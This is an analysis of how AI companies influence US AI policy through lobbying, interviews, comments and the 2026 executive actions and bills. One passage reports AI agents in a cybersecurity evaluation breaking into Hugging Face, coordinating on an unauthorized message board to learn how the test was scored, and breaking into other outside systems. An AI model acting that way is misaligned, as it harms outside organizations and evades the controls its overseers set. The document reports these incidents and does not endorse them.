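For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They asked how companies try to influence US policy on general-purpose AI. The table shows five of the channels the experts identified most often.

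| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost America a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and informational events |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to well-known executives |

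Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials work on and how they describe them. A company that persuades officials to see AI mainly as a race with China may never need to argue against a particular test. Companies also set the agenda by publishing their own safety rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which officials can treat as the starting point for regulation.

Written comments hardly feature in these results. One expert cited the many companies that had commented on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a possible example of officials getting more information than they can assess. This doesn't show that comments are unimportant, because the researchers gave interviewees a list of channels to consider, and "advocacy" was broad enough to include comments.

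The researchers also did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The two interviewees from government were a current and a former congressional staffer, so the study has no inside account of how an agency uses its docket. Because the questions were about industry, the interviews provide little evidence of how safety groups reach officials. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, meaning bent it to their own benefit at the public's expense.

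Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, a company's filings show the position it is willing to state publicly, but it may tell officials something different.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues used news coverage instead of interviews and coded 249 instances of influence from 100 articles. This method doesn't rely on a few experts' memories, but it misses any influence that reporters didn't uncover. Congressional hearings are easier to study because they are recorded. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes the themes of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings from 2023 and 2024.

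### Lobbying disclosures

Federal lobbyists have to disclose their clients and the subjects they work on. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched the House of Representatives' records for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, had worked on these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022.

Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. By contrast, individuals sent about 93% of the comments in the AI Action Plan docket. Anyone judging participation by the docket alone would badly underestimate how much of what federal officials hear about AI comes from business.

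The 82% covers all corporate lobbyists, including any from Anthropic who ask for stricter testing, so it doesn't measure lobbying against safety rules. Most of these lobbyists also work on other issues, and the 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists include Walmart and the medical device maker Medtronic but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that their search for set phrases misses some lobbying. They wrote for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate AI.

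Anthropic and OpenAI's lobbying spending is small but growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the next three months they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, Quartz (2026) reported. By comparison, lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

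Lobbying disclosures list subjects and institutions, but not what lobbyists asked for or how officials replied. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and that its lobbyists went to the White House and the Commerce Department, among other places. Anthropic had covered much the same subjects in its Action Plan filing, so these records can't separate the effects of its lobbying from those of its comment. One of Wei and colleagues' experts thought executives' personal relationships were important, but these may not appear in either the disclosures or the comments.

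### Events of 2026

| Date | Event | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | President Trump rejects a stronger draft order hours before he was due to sign it | A former White House AI adviser reportedly objected |
| June 2 | The President signs Executive Order 14409 | No comment period in the text |
| Mid-June | The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Directive to one company |
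| Late June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | Government request to one company |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | None in any policy process |
| August 3 | The White House says its voluntary testing framework is finished | Companies review it at a closed meeting the next day |
| September 9 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | Public statement |
| September 16 | Twenty organizations write to Senate leaders | Open letter |
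| October 15 | A federal AI task force meets for the first time | No reported comment period |
| December 4 | Congress has three major proposals on frontier AI | Open to lobbying, letters and testimony |

In the June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the President gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Companies that joined would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

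The President ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing. The tests cover only hacking, and the order never mentions biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. It also warns that a voluntary system could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

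The government soon took much firmer action outside the framework. Gao (2026), in a Chinese-language report for the business news outlet Yicai, says that an export-control directive in mid-June forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access, though it mentions only one model. Gao also reports that later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one.

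These cases cast doubt on whether the system as a whole is voluntary. Gao quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, as saying that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it assessed models and what justified the restrictions on Anthropic.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. According to Gao, Anthropic also confirmed that its agents had broken into outside systems during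 tests.

The White House announced on August 3 that the testing framework was finished, but it did not disclose the document or the measures that testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). More than ten companies reviewed it at the White House the next day. Some details emerged afterwards, including an exemption for open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Gao reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been quite finished. On September 10, CBS News found that it was still unpublished.

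OpenAI made its request the day before, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, with independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. Lehane also wanted developers to monitor their models for misalignment and to notify any organization whose security a model had breached. In its 2025 filing, OpenAI had wanted testing to be purely voluntary.

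Stanciuc (2026) cautions in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The caution is fair, but Lehane wanted the federal rules to cover only the few well-resourced frontier laboratories, so they would place little burden on startups.

A week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their main demands were binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. They wrote that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, and the Institute for Family Studies. Five individuals also signed, including MIRI's Malo Bourgon.

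By December 4 Congress had three major proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in other ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
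- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

Any of them would give the coalition what it wants on state laws, but the FRONTIER Act falls short of the coalition's first demand. The House already had a version of that act by early August, so the letter cannot have prompted it.

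### Decisions without a comment period

None of the executive branch's steps seems to have included a public comment period. The order probably did not legally need one, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President. The Commerce Department addressed its directive to a single company. The President told agencies to work with developers on the framework and gave the public no role.

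NIST's agents docket, which closed in March 2026, was the nearest opportunity to comment, but NIST had asked about securing agents, not about giving the government early access to unreleased models. In October, after the President had signed the order, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold for a covered model and also decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposed using federally funded research centers as independent assessors.

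The new task force offers another route for such proposals. *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the task force set up committees and a study of risks at its first meeting. Later that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the proposal to the task force's work.

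The secrecy of the August framework also means that nobody outside government and the invited companies can check it for proposals from earlier comments, the way researchers checked the AI Action Plan.

### Did earlier comments prepare the ground?

Officials were paying more attention to dangerous hacking abilities by June 2026 and to loss of control after July. Earlier comments could have helped by making the risks familiar and supplying proposals that officials could use when they wanted them.

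The best evidence for this is that the June order resembles OpenAI's filing of March 2025. OpenAI had asked for voluntary cooperation with the government on testing and strong protection for company information, and the President ordered both. But OpenAI wanted the AI Safety Institute to be companies' main point of contact, while the President gave the central role to security agencies and had them consult NIST. Lehane also promoted the idea in a press interview at the time (Insurance Journal, 2025), so officials could have learned of it without reading the filing.

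Some safety advocates also had proposals ready before the July incidents. The Future of Life Institute asked NIST in March for independent assessment of agents, then signed the September letter demanding something similar from Congress. The two requests show that the institute was persistent, but not that any senator had read its March filing.

Two facts count against public comments as the main reason officials acted in June 2026. Safety groups and companies had warned about dangerous models since at least 2023, and for much of that time federal policy moved away from regulation. Because the warnings hardly changed, they can't by themselves explain the timing. Commenters had also written at length about biological weapons, but the President ordered tests only of hacking. If he had been following the comments, he would probably have included both.

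Parts of the order may also have a simpler source, President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump had revoked. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the two orders are similar, so officials could have reused the earlier text regardless of what the public had written since.

### Did incidents and private contacts do the work?

The July break-ins came too late to explain the June order or the existence of the August framework, whose deadline the President had already set. They may have changed the framework's contents, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

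New AI capabilities are a better explanation for the order. In a note on Mondaq (2026), lawyers name new frontier models as the catalyst. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure as the order's main purposes. That would make sense if the administration was worried about what those models could do to computer systems.

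The clearest single example of a changed decision comes from private contact. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a memo from a lobbying firm, the President rejected the May draft, reportedly after David Sacks, the former AI czar, raised concerns, and then signed a scaled-back version. The account is secondhand, but it includes an earlier text, an objection and a weaker later text, which most docket studies lack. It also shows that private contacts can reduce the government's response to a risk. Access seems to have affected how strict the order was more than whether officials cared about the subject.

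The exemption for open models is harder to attribute. Companies that favor open models were at the August meeting, so they may have asked for it there. But supporters of open models had made the same case in dockets since 2024, and the White House had already endorsed open models in the Action Plan.

Incidents seem to matter more after July. The coalition told senators that the summer's events "demand a strong response". Lehane proposed notifying affected organizations, which is almost exactly what Hugging Face would have needed. IAPP links Congress's interest in AI to autonomous cyberattacks. In October, federal guidance defined a "control incident" for the first time in this sequence. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would also fit an agent that attacks another company without instructions.

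Even here, the dates can mislead, because OpenAI's support for compulsory rules may have begun before the break-ins. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reports that the company endorsed Illinois's approach to frontier safety, which includes mandatory outside audits. On July 15, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane also welcomed frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois. He attributes the company's later support for some California bills to a recent jump in capabilities and does not give the break-ins as the reason. Advocates who had wanted binding rules for years would also naturally cite the newest incident, whether or not it had changed their minds.

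The evidence therefore best supports the view that new hacking abilities triggered the June order and that the July incidents were a reason for the later attention to loss of control. Public comments probably influenced the proposals more than the timing. A researcher could test this by comparing the May draft with the signed order and the August framework, then checking both sets of changes against filed comments and records of White House meetings.
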